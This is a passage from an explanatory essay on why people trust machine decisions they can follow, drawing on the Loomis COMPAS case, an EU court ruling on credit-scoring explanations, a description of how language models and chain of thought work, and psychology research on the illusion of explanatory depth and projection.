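# Why people feel safer with machine decisions they can understand, and whether machines reason as people do

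## The intuition, and the terms needed to test it

Courts, hospitals, banks and employers use computer programs to score and rank people, and many people now ask questions of AI systems that answer in ordinary language. People tend to trust such programs more when they can follow the reasons for the output, and many picture an AI system as a person who thinks faster. Together, these tendencies make it seem like common sense that a decision people can follow comes from reasoning like their own, so they can check it and safely rely on it. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument on people, and computer scientists have tested other parts on the systems.

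### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis took the demand to know a program's reasons to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In early 2013 the state charged him with five counts over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and admitted only the two lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. A corrections officer then wrote the usual background report for the judge and attached an assessment from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of further crime from a defendant's record and an interview. The assessment was a bar chart that rated Loomis from one to ten on his risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, and it showed a high risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. Loomis received six years in prison and five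 years of extended supervision, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017).

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could learn how the program turned his answers into a score. A defendant has a due process right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a score whose workings he could not see. (He also objected that the score described groups and not him, and that it took gender into account.)

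In July 2016 the court ruled against him. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State v. Loomis* that he could at least check what went into the program. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could dispute any answer and argue that the resulting scores were wrong. This addresses only part of his complaint, because he still could not tell how much the 12 arrests added to his score. The court did restrict how judges use the scores. Risk scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, the judge must give reasons for the sentence that do not depend on the scores, and any report containing them must include written cautions, including one that the method is secret. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

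Loomis's lawyer told the court that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS. That was a position on what the law allows, so it doesn't show how Loomis felt. Still, *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) starts from the same asymmetry, that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, although nobody can directly observe a judge's reasoning either. Wisconsin does require judges to explain their sentences, and this judge gave reasons. The judge also said later that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores. The higher court accepted that statement but had no way to test it.

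### Three sources of opacity

COMPAS was opaque to the people in that courtroom. A system can be opaque because someone is hiding its method, because the reader lacks the training to follow it, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow.

Secrecy was Loomis's own complaint. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, separate it from the program's complexity and point out that COMPAS is not a modern machine-learning method at all. Its documentation describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

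score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The company does not publish the weights, w₁ to w₅, or the rules that turn questionnaire answers into the last three quantities. A clerk who had both could work out the score on paper. The job would be tedious, because the questionnaire supplies 137 variables, and a typing error in any of them could go unnoticed.

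Secrecy also prevents outsiders from confirming the maker's own description of the program. Northpointe (2011) calls the risk scales linear equations in its user guide, which would mean that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and her colleagues tested this on records from Broward County, Florida. They looked for people with no known criminal history whose current arrest was their first, because such people should have the lowest score possible at their age. Under a linear formula, those lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a bent one. The researchers estimate that each year of age lowers the raw score for general reoffending by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 between 33 and 50, and 0.021 after that. The estimate assumes that the records contain a person of minimal risk at most ages, which the researchers could verify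 only in part because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers. They call their formula a conjecture, and only the company could confirm or refute it.

Lack of training is a separate obstacle, and disclosure doesn't remove it. For example, Northpointe openly explains its scale from one to ten in the guide, but a judge who has never seen this kind of scale can still misread it. A score of eight means that the person's raw score is higher than those of roughly 70 percent of a comparison group, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of committing a new crime. What the score implies about danger depends on who is in that group. Northpointe warns that if the group consists mostly of people with a low risk of violence, someone who is not especially likely to be violent can get a high score.

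The *Harvard Law Review* comment concludes that most judges are unlikely to understand such tools, and cites the concurring opinion of Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". Her account only partly supports that conclusion, because some of the court's difficulty came from a lack of information rather than a lack of training. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides about the program, and the lawyers had few answers. The court had also declined Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy.

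The complexity of a learned system is an obstacle even when the other two are gone. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. Its makers can have access to every number in it and all the relevant expertise, and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. This is true of language models but not, by Northpointe's description, of COMPAS.

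### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a system trained to continue text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, of which a large model has dozens. Each layer uses arithmetic and stored numbers called weights to combine each token's list with the lists for earlier tokens, producing a new list for the next layer. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

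Training sets the weights, which start out random. A training program takes a passage of text and finds the probability, p, that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for that prediction is −log p, which is about 0.7 when the model gave the right token a probability of one half and about 4.6 when it gave it one in a hundred. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually train the model further to favour answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as having the correct result for a sum. Engineers do not write the rule that the finished model uses to answer a given question.

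A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They depend on the text, whereas the weights stay the same from one question to the next. Anyone who runs the model can record all the activations, and can also carry out an intervention, which means changing some of them to see whether the answer changes. But these numbers have no labels, so a company that published all the billions of weights in a large model would end the secrecy without explaining what any of them is for.

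Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. It produces this text one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next, so the model can use the written 340 and 68 when it computes the total. But each token also requires a full pass through the model's layers, and the text does not show the calculations in that pass. A reader will find the three written steps familiar, but cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used that method to reach 408.

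### Trust and reliance, legible and faithful

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a system when they have something to lose if it fails. Reliance is whether they follow the system's advice or override it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behaviour. A driver in a strange city may rely on a navigation app she doesn't trust because she has no map. Her brother may trust the same app but ignore it on the streets where he grew up.

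Reliance is the easier of the two to observe, but it can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis note that a person who agrees with a system may not have been influenced by its advice, since they might have made the same decision anyway. The Wisconsin judge, for example, claimed that the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS scores. In law, "reliance" has a narrower meaning. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, in an opinion separate from Bradley's, wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it in sentencing, by which she meant letting the score determine the sentence.

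A decision is legible when a person can follow the grounds given for it, whether or not those are the real grounds. An explanation is faithful when it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that the brake pads are worn and need replacing. The customer can follow this, but if the mechanic is recommending new pads to everyone that week because the garage has too many in stock, the explanation is legible and unfaithful, even if these particular pads happen to be worn. If instead the garage's diagnostic computer triggered the repair and printed a string of fault codes, the printout is faithful but not legible to the customer. The published formula for COMPAS may be legible and unfaithful, like the mechanic's explanation. Anyone can follow a weighted sum, but if Rudin and her colleagues are right about age, it is not quite the calculation that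 produced the scores.

### The argument

With these terms, the common-sense view becomes an argument with four premises:

1. People feel safer with decisions that they feel they understand.
2. That feeling tracks real understanding, and it leads people to rely well.
3. The machine reasons enough like a person for our ways of predicting and checking people to work on it.
4. The reasons the machine shows are the ones that produced the decision.

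Therefore legible machine decisions are safer to rely on.

The premise that people feel safer describes what draws them to legible decisions. The other three premises are needed to show that this attraction is a sound guide to safety. If any of those three is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true for another reason. For instance, legible decisions might be safer because outside experts can find the mistakes in them.

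The claim that people feel safer with machine decisions they can understand is the easiest to test. An experimenter can raise or lower people's sense of understanding without changing the decision, and ask how much they would trust it. If trust stayed the same, or was higher for the system people felt they understood less, that would count against the claim.

The premise about relying well assumes both that people who feel they understand a system do understand it, and that understanding it leads them to rely on it well. Either claim could fail without the other. People might rate their understanding highly but be unable to explain the system or predict what it will do. Or they might understand it reasonably well and still rely on it badly. The standard here is warranted reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that made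 people more likely to follow good and bad advice by the same amount would not meet that standard, even if they found it satisfying.

The premise that the machine reasons enough like a person would be weakened if the habits people use to judge one another failed when applied to the machine. We expect someone who can solve a hard problem to manage an easier one of the same kind, and we expect a careful-looking argument to come from someone who took care. If a system regularly violated such expectations, experience with people would be a poor guide to where it goes wrong. Evidence from inside the model could also count against the premise, if it showed a process whose typical errors are ones that human checkers do not think to look for. Mere difference from human thought is not enough. A pocket calculator adds in binary, as no bookkeeper does, and people can still check it by estimating the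 total.

The premise about the machine's stated reasons requires only that they include the factors that decided the answer, since no explanation mentions everything. The premise would fail if researchers added a cue to a question and the answer changed, but the written reasoning never mentioned the cue. There would also be some reason to doubt it if they altered the written steps and the answer stayed the same. That would be weaker evidence, because a student who gets one line of a proof wrong may still know from elsewhere how it has to end.

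## Why a decision feels safer when people understand it

People who can follow a decision can predict it, spot mistakes in it, contest it and adapt to it in ways that people who see only the result cannot. Suppose a bank publishes a rule that it refuses a loan to anyone whose monthly debt payments would come to more than 40 percent of their income. A woman who earns €3,000 a month knows that her limit is €1,200, so she can predict the answer before she applies. If the bank turns her down at €1,100, she can tell that someone has made a mistake. She may find that the bank is still counting a car loan she paid off last year, and she can contest the refusal by sending in the final statement. If the bank's figures turn out to be right, she can ask for a smaller loan or pay off a credit card first.

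She can also see that the bank applied a rule, so a neighbour with the same income and debts would have received the same answer, whatever the staff thought of either of them. She can't act on this knowledge, but it may reassure her that nobody singled her out. It doesn't reassure everyone. Loomis objected to his COMPAS score partly because it was based on a general rule.

These benefits depend on the bank using the rule it publishes. If it secretly scores people by postcode as well, the woman will predict wrongly, and clearing her credit card may achieve nothing. Until the refusal arrives, though, she will feel just as safe as if the bank used only the published rule.

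### The refused phone contract

A customer in Austria, called CK in the court papers, received an explanation that did not fit the decision. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. CK could understand the explanation well enough to notice the contradiction, but not to find out where the mistake was.

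An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company owed CK a better explanation. The company added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, declined to act, saying she had already been told enough. When CK challenged this, a Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what a sufficient explanation would include. The expert's list included the personal data behind the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, and the value the company had assigned her for each factor. It also included a year's worth of other scores from the same formula, so that CK could check whether the company had told her the truth.

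The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, how much of this the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation when a significant decision about them is fully automated. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation must therefore be accurate as well as understandable, and CK's was not accurate if the score she received was not the one that decided her case.

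The judges' main reason was that the regulation lets people challenge an automated decision, and they reasoned that this right would fall short of its purpose if people had to use it without understanding the grounds for the decision. Their reasoning does not depend on whether an explanation makes anyone feel safer. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also mentions that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which would help them change their conduct. Loomis never had this information about his COMPAS score.

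The company does not have to give its trade secrets directly to the customer, but it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The court ruled out national laws, such as Austria's, that deny access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake. In Loomis's case, by contrast, the method was kept secret from the judge too.

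### Performance, process and purpose

An explanation is only one thing that can make a person willing to depend on a machine. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people come to rely on automation and grouped the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. For example, an electricity company might install a thermostat free of charge. Its performance is what it does, and the householder can see that the house has been warm every morning since October. Its process is how it does this, by comparing the room with a set temperature and switching on the heating when the room is colder. Its purpose is what the company built it for. A householder who learns that it also turns the heating down when electricity is scarce may trust it less, even though the house has been warm so far and the mechanism is easy to understand.

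Legibility provides the second ground for trust by letting people see the process. According to Lee and See, though, people tend to trust automation if they can understand its workings and those workings also seem capable of doing what they want. An explanation can therefore lower trust. If the householder learns that the thermostat takes its reading in the hall, next to a draughty front door, she understands it better but has a new reason to doubt it.

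The human counterpart of process is integrity, which means keeping to principles that the other person accepts. This may help explain why the customer finds it reassuring that the bank follows a rule.

People also infer one ground for trust from another. After watching a machine work well for a year, someone may conclude that its process is sound without examining it. Someone who has read how a machine works may likewise expect it to perform well without having tried it. When a system is new, an explanation of its process may be most of the evidence people have. Trust based on a single ground tends to be more fragile, according to Lee and See, so people who know only how a system works may quickly lose confidence when it fails.

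### Explaining a skin cancer test

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) ran five experiments with 2,699 people to test whether feeling that they understand a medical service makes people more willing to use it. In a typical experiment, participants read that either a doctor or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They then rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way the doctor or algorithm did this.

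People claimed to understand doctors better than algorithms, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Part of this claimed understanding was an illusion, since people rated their understanding of doctors lower after trying to explain what a doctor does. The researchers then gave some participants a short explanation. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes one version, a single diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm judges a mole by its asymmetry, border, colour and diameter.

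The team ran the comparison with and without a diagram twice. In results that it circulated before the journal article appeared, the average ratings out of 7 were:

| | Understanding, no diagram | Understanding, with diagram | Willingness to use, no diagram | Willingness to use, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment: doctor | 5.31 | 5.79 | 5.18 | 5.32 |
| One experiment: algorithm | 4.20 | 5.71 | 4.61 | 5.31 |
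| The other: doctor | 5.20 | 6.15 | 5.73 | 6.07 |
| The other: algorithm | 4.50 | 5.92 | 4.66 | 5.49 |

In both experiments the diagram made people more willing to use the algorithm, by 0.70 points in one and 0.83 in the other. This directly supports the premise that people feel safer with decisions they feel they understand, to the extent that willingness to use a service reflects feeling safe. In the first pair of rows, the preference for the doctor disappeared. In the second, it shrank from 1.07 points to 0.58, although people now felt they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor, so something besides understanding still made them less willing to use the algorithm. Explaining the doctor's method had much less effect on willingness, perhaps because people already trusted doctors for other reasons, such as their training.

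The diagram may also have taught people how the algorithm works and shown them that it checks sensible things, such as the border and colour of a mole. That would fit Lee and See's condition that the process must seem capable. But the experiments can't show how people would have responded to a diagram of an unconvincing method.

Cadario and colleagues then tested the idea outside the laboratory with Google search ads for SkinVision, a real app that assesses the risk of skin cancer from photographs. The plain ad said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the explanatory ad said that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Over five days the ads appeared 14,013 times and drew 698 clicks. People clicked on the plain ad 3.29 percent of the times it appeared and on the explanatory ad 6.36 percent of the times. The odds of a click were about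 twice as high for the explanatory ad (an odds ratio of 1.99).

That is a large difference for a few added words, but a click only took people to the app's page in a store, where they could simply leave. Clicking therefore required far less trust than acting on a cancer assessment. The longer ad may also have matched some people's searches, such as a question about the colour of a mole.

Feeling that they don't understand a system can also put people off it, even when it would serve them better. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared how well computers and humans predict which jokes a person will find funny. Humans ought to do well at this, especially if they know the person. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, Dina Gerdeman's article for *Forbes*. The computer's predictions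 beat those of strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on it. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that the way humans pick jokes is easier to understand.

### How much of trust goes with explanation

Individual experiments can show that an explanation makes a difference, but not how much explanations usually matter. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, most of which measured trust with questionnaires. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Atf and Lewis call the result "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper.

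Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other. Here 0.196² is about 0.038, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4 percent of the differences in trust. The other 96 percent comes from everything else, including errors in measuring trust. If ratings of explainability and trust both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 users who rate a system's explanations above the median will also trust the system more than the median user does. If the two ratings were unrelated, about 50 would.

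Results also differ widely between the studies behind this average, and about 78 percent of the variation is beyond what chance would produce. An estimate based on the variance that Atf and Lewis report (0.009) puts the true correlation in most settings between about zero and just under 0.4. The link between explanation and trust would therefore range from almost none in some settings to about twice the average strength in others.

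These figures need some caution. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies, yet they also count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by methods such as interviews and observation, and it is not clear how those studies produced a correlation. A correlation also doesn't show which thing causes the other, so some of it could come from people who already trusted a system and so rated its explanations more highly.

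The average link between explanations and trust could be weak even if people care a great deal about explanations. If good explanations raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, the two effects partly cancel out. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from another paper by Rudin and colleagues, who argue that an interpretable model may create distrust because it lets users decide for themselves whether to trust it.

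People's trust in a system may also depend partly on why they think it was made. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a digital tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the details of how it calculated the figures, but these details did little to change their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, not a company looking for profit.

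### Advice without reasons

People will also follow a machine that gives them no reasons at all. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice, and let them guess again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true figure. Half of them read that it came from other people and half that an algorithm had calculated it from other people's estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

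weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it completely. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would move to about 156 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm, and to about 154 if they thought it came from people. The gap is 0.42 standard deviations, usually called a small to medium effect.

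Logg and colleagues found the same pattern when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). They then asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice. In another experiment, where people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88 percent chose the algorithm's over another participant's, and 66 percent chose it over their own.

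This is good evidence that people do not need to see how a machine works to rely on it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that understanding adds to trust, because the human advisers gave no reasons either and the experiments did not vary how well people understood either source. Logg and colleagues also did not ask people how well they felt they understood the algorithm. When they asked people in related samples what an algorithm is, 42 percent described it as mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People may have felt that this was enough understanding for the task of guessing a weight from many estimates.

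The preference also had limits. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. Nobody in these experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. In earlier research, seeing one had turned people towards human judgment.

Larger reviews find both attitudes. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). The aversion varied with what researchers called the system and what it was for. According to MIT Sloan's summary of *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of more than 160 studies, people tend to prefer AI when they consider it more capable than a human and the task, such as forecasting a product's sales, doesn't call for attention to them as individuals. That would help explain why people turned down the computer's jokes but accepted its estimate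 of a stranger's weight.

Lee and See's scheme counts perceived capability as part of performance, so people can trust a machine with a reputation for being right even without an explanation. Logg and colleagues give the example of weather forecasts. Most people have grown comfortable with forecasts from meteorological models over decades of widespread use, though few could explain how a model arrives at a 70 percent chance of rain.

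## Feeling that one understands, and understanding

People often think they know how everyday devices such as zippers, speedometers and door locks work, but mostly can't explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it in detail. If the illusion also applies to decisions, feeling that one understands a decision is poor evidence of understanding it.

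### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil identified the illusion in 2002 and devised the usual test for it, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding of those four things again, their ratings were lower.

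Someone who rates her understanding of zippers as a 5 might write that the slider presses two rows of teeth together, and then realise she doesn't know why the teeth stay together after the slider has moved on. She has never needed to know, because a zipper works whether or not she understands it.

Adults are much better at judging their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures than their knowledge of how things work, as Mills and Keil (2004) note in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*. A person who doesn't know the capital of Australia finds out as soon as she tries to name it. With a mechanism, she can mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it does it. In everyday language, the same question can ask about either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants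 instructions, not a lesson on radio waves.

People may also count other people's knowledge as their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may arise partly because people believe they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily supply. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, found some support for this. The more people thought society understood devices or mental disorders, the better they thought they understood them personally. The correlations were modest, at about 0.3 for ratings given before explaining and about 0.4 for ratings given afterwards, and some people may give high ratings to everything.

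Zeveney and Marsh also tested whether people must explain something to lose confidence in their understanding of it, or whether thinking about it is enough. They asked 100 people to rate their understanding of eight mental disorders, including depression and schizophrenia. Half then explained each disorder, and their average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31. The other half listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could, and their average barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. Similarly, in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), explaining how a policy would work lowered people's sense of understanding, but listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not.

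Many explanations of machine decisions are lists too. Cadario and colleagues used a skin cancer diagram that names four features of a mole. A patient could recite all four without knowing whether an irregular border outweighs a normal colour, and reciting them might never make her notice that she doesn't know.

### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

Bonezzi and colleagues applied the test to decision-makers. In three online experiments with about 400 people each, participants read about either a human or an algorithm doing a job. A judge assessed the risk that a prisoner would reoffend if released on parole, a recruiter reviewed video interviews, or a radiologist looked for disease in MRI scans. Half the participants rated their understanding straight away. The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. The average ratings out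 of 7 were:

| | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm reviewing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm examining scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

The two columns come from different people, so nobody in these experiments lowered a rating they had already given.

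People who rated straight away felt they understood the judge better than the algorithm by 1.39 points. Among those who had first tried to explain, the gap was 0.19. The gap was also smaller in the group that had tried to explain for the radiologist (0.33, against 1.52) and the recruiter (0.80, against 1.77). Given how much individual ratings varied, chance could easily produce gaps as small as 0.19 and 0.33, but 0.80 is too large to put down to chance. Some people may have had good reason to feel they understood the recruiter better, since far more of them will have been in a job interview than read an MRI scan.

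The algorithm that assessed prisoners was COMPAS, the program used in Eric Loomis's case. Its maker keeps the formula secret, yet participants rated their understanding of the program at nearly 4 out of 7.

### Using oneself as a guide

Bonezzi and colleagues explain why people feel they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones partly by projection, which means judging how others decide by imagining how one would decide oneself. A woman who wonders how a judge decides on parole might imagine the hearing, notice that she would look at the crime and at whether the prisoner seemed sorry, and then feel that she knows how judges decide. She is less likely to imagine herself in the place of a program.

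If this is right, making people feel more able to make a decision should make them feel they understand a judge better, but not an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told half of 400 participants that assessing a prisoner's risk is rather easy and that ordinary people are good at it. They told the other half that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants rated how well they understood how they would assess the risk themselves, and then how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm does it. Those told the task was easy rated their own understanding higher than those told it was difficult (4.53 compared with 3.98). They also rated their understanding of the judge higher (4.64 compared with 3.76), but ratings for the algorithm were almost the same in both groups (3.99 and 3.96).

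People's understanding of themselves also correlated more strongly with their understanding of the judge (0.760) than with their understanding of the algorithm (0.478). When squared, these correlations show that ratings of oneself account for about 58 percent of the variation in ratings of the judge and 23 percent for the algorithm. The correlation for the algorithm is still well above zero, perhaps because people project onto algorithms too, or because some people give high ratings whatever the question. That habit should affect both correlations, though, so the difference between them is better evidence of projection than either correlation alone.

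The messages may also have worked without projection. Judges are people, so participants who were told that people are good at assessing risk could have concluded that judges are too, without thinking about themselves.

In another experiment, researchers tried to interrupt projection. Some participants wrote about how they fundamentally differed from a radiologist or an algorithm before rating it. This lowered the radiologist's average rating from 4.17 to 3.25. The algorithm's rating rose from 3.23 to 3.51, but that change could be due to chance. The result fits projection, but participants may have written about the radiologist's years of medical training, which could have lowered their ratings just by reminding them of what they had never learned.

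The researchers ran a similar test with recruiters and added a question about trust, which they report in *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*. Three hundred people imagined that they had applied for a job and that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them on the basis of a video interview. They gave these average ratings:

| | Sense of understanding | Trust in the decision |
|---|---|---|
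| Recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after writing about differences | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

The researchers estimated that the sense of understanding accounted for 0.44 of the 1.18 points by which people trusted the recruiter more than the algorithm. People rated understanding and trust in the same sitting, so the estimate can't establish that one caused the other. But participants received no information about how either decision-maker worked, so the feeling of understanding that rose and fell with their trust wasn't based on anything they learned in the experiment.

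### What a lower rating can show

When people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, they have become less sure of themselves, but the drop doesn't show how much they knew. None of Bonezzi's participants had to predict what a judge would decide, so their first ratings could have been about right and their second ratings too low.

People may also take "understand" to mean different things in the two ratings. Someone who first says she understands how judges decide on parole may mean she knows that they consider the crime, the prisoner's record and his behaviour in prison, and she may well be correct. After being asked to explain the process in detail, she may take "understand" to mean knowing how a judge combines these things, and give herself a 3.

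Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that struggling to explain one device, such as a zipper, made people less sure that they understood others, such as helicopters. They asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained, and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the five they had not.

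In a second experiment, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. Their ratings of the devices still fell by 0.19 points. Among people who explained a device, ratings fell by 0.36 for that device and 0.44 for the others. So roughly half of the usual fall may have nothing to do with explaining. Meyers and colleagues raise the possibility that people who hear the same question twice take it as a hint that their first answer was too high. Earlier studies had usually found no fall in their comparison groups, and Zeveney and Marsh found none among the people who listed characteristics.

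Repeated questioning can't explain the results for judges, recruiters and radiologists, because the people asked about them rated their understanding only once. A general loss of confidence might explain them. After explaining, people rated their understanding of every decision-maker at about 3 on average. If failing at any hard explanation leads people to answer "about 3" to whatever they're asked next, the judge's rating would fall further than the algorithm's simply because it started higher. A group that explained something unrelated, such as a zipper, would have tested this, but Bonezzi and colleagues didn't include one.

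The ratings people gave before explaining anything do not have this problem. They show that people claim to understand human decision-makers better than algorithms when they have no information about either. To test whether people actually understand humans better, researchers would need to ask them to predict the decisions of both in new cases and count how often they were right.

### An explanation that nobody reads

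Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people feel they understand an algorithm when they merely believe an explanation of it is available, even if they never open the explanation. They attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. The effect depended in part on how useful people thought the explanation would be for getting more out of the algorithm. They also found that this false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason.

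The right to an explanation, which the EU's highest court upheld in the case of the Austrian phone customer CK, might therefore reassure many customers who never use it. Some of that reassurance could be justified, because a company that must explain its decisions to anyone who asks has a reason to avoid rules it would be embarrassed to defend. But a customer who hasn't read the explanation still can't tell whether the company made a mistake about her.

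### The reasons people give for their own choices

Projection starts from a person's view of how she makes decisions, and that view can be wrong too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by naming a plausible cause rather than by observing their own thinking.

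Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they often explained the choice readily, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

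People also misjudge their own decisions in advance. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019), participants made up their minds about paintings, other people and other things sooner than people had predicted. The predictors had already seen what they were to judge, so they knew what they were imagining. They misjudged how much information a decision takes, but this doesn't show that people give false reasons afterwards.

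The shoppers' explanations were easy to understand but did not give the real causes of their choices. Such errors are easy to produce with stockings and photographs, however, because nothing depended on the choice, and with identical stockings there was no good reason to find. A judge who has read a file, heard both lawyers and taken notes may know much more about why she decided as she did. These experiments show that sincere explanations can be wrong, but they don't measure how often judges' explanations are wrong.

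### Whether machines face a double standard

If judges can't always report their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more of a program. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues make this argument and suggest that people hold machines to too high a standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The researchers still want machines to give explanations, but of the kind people give one another. A judge justifies a sentence by her aims and her beliefs about the case, and nobody asks her to explain what her neurons did. On this view, people should not expect an account of a program's inner parts either.

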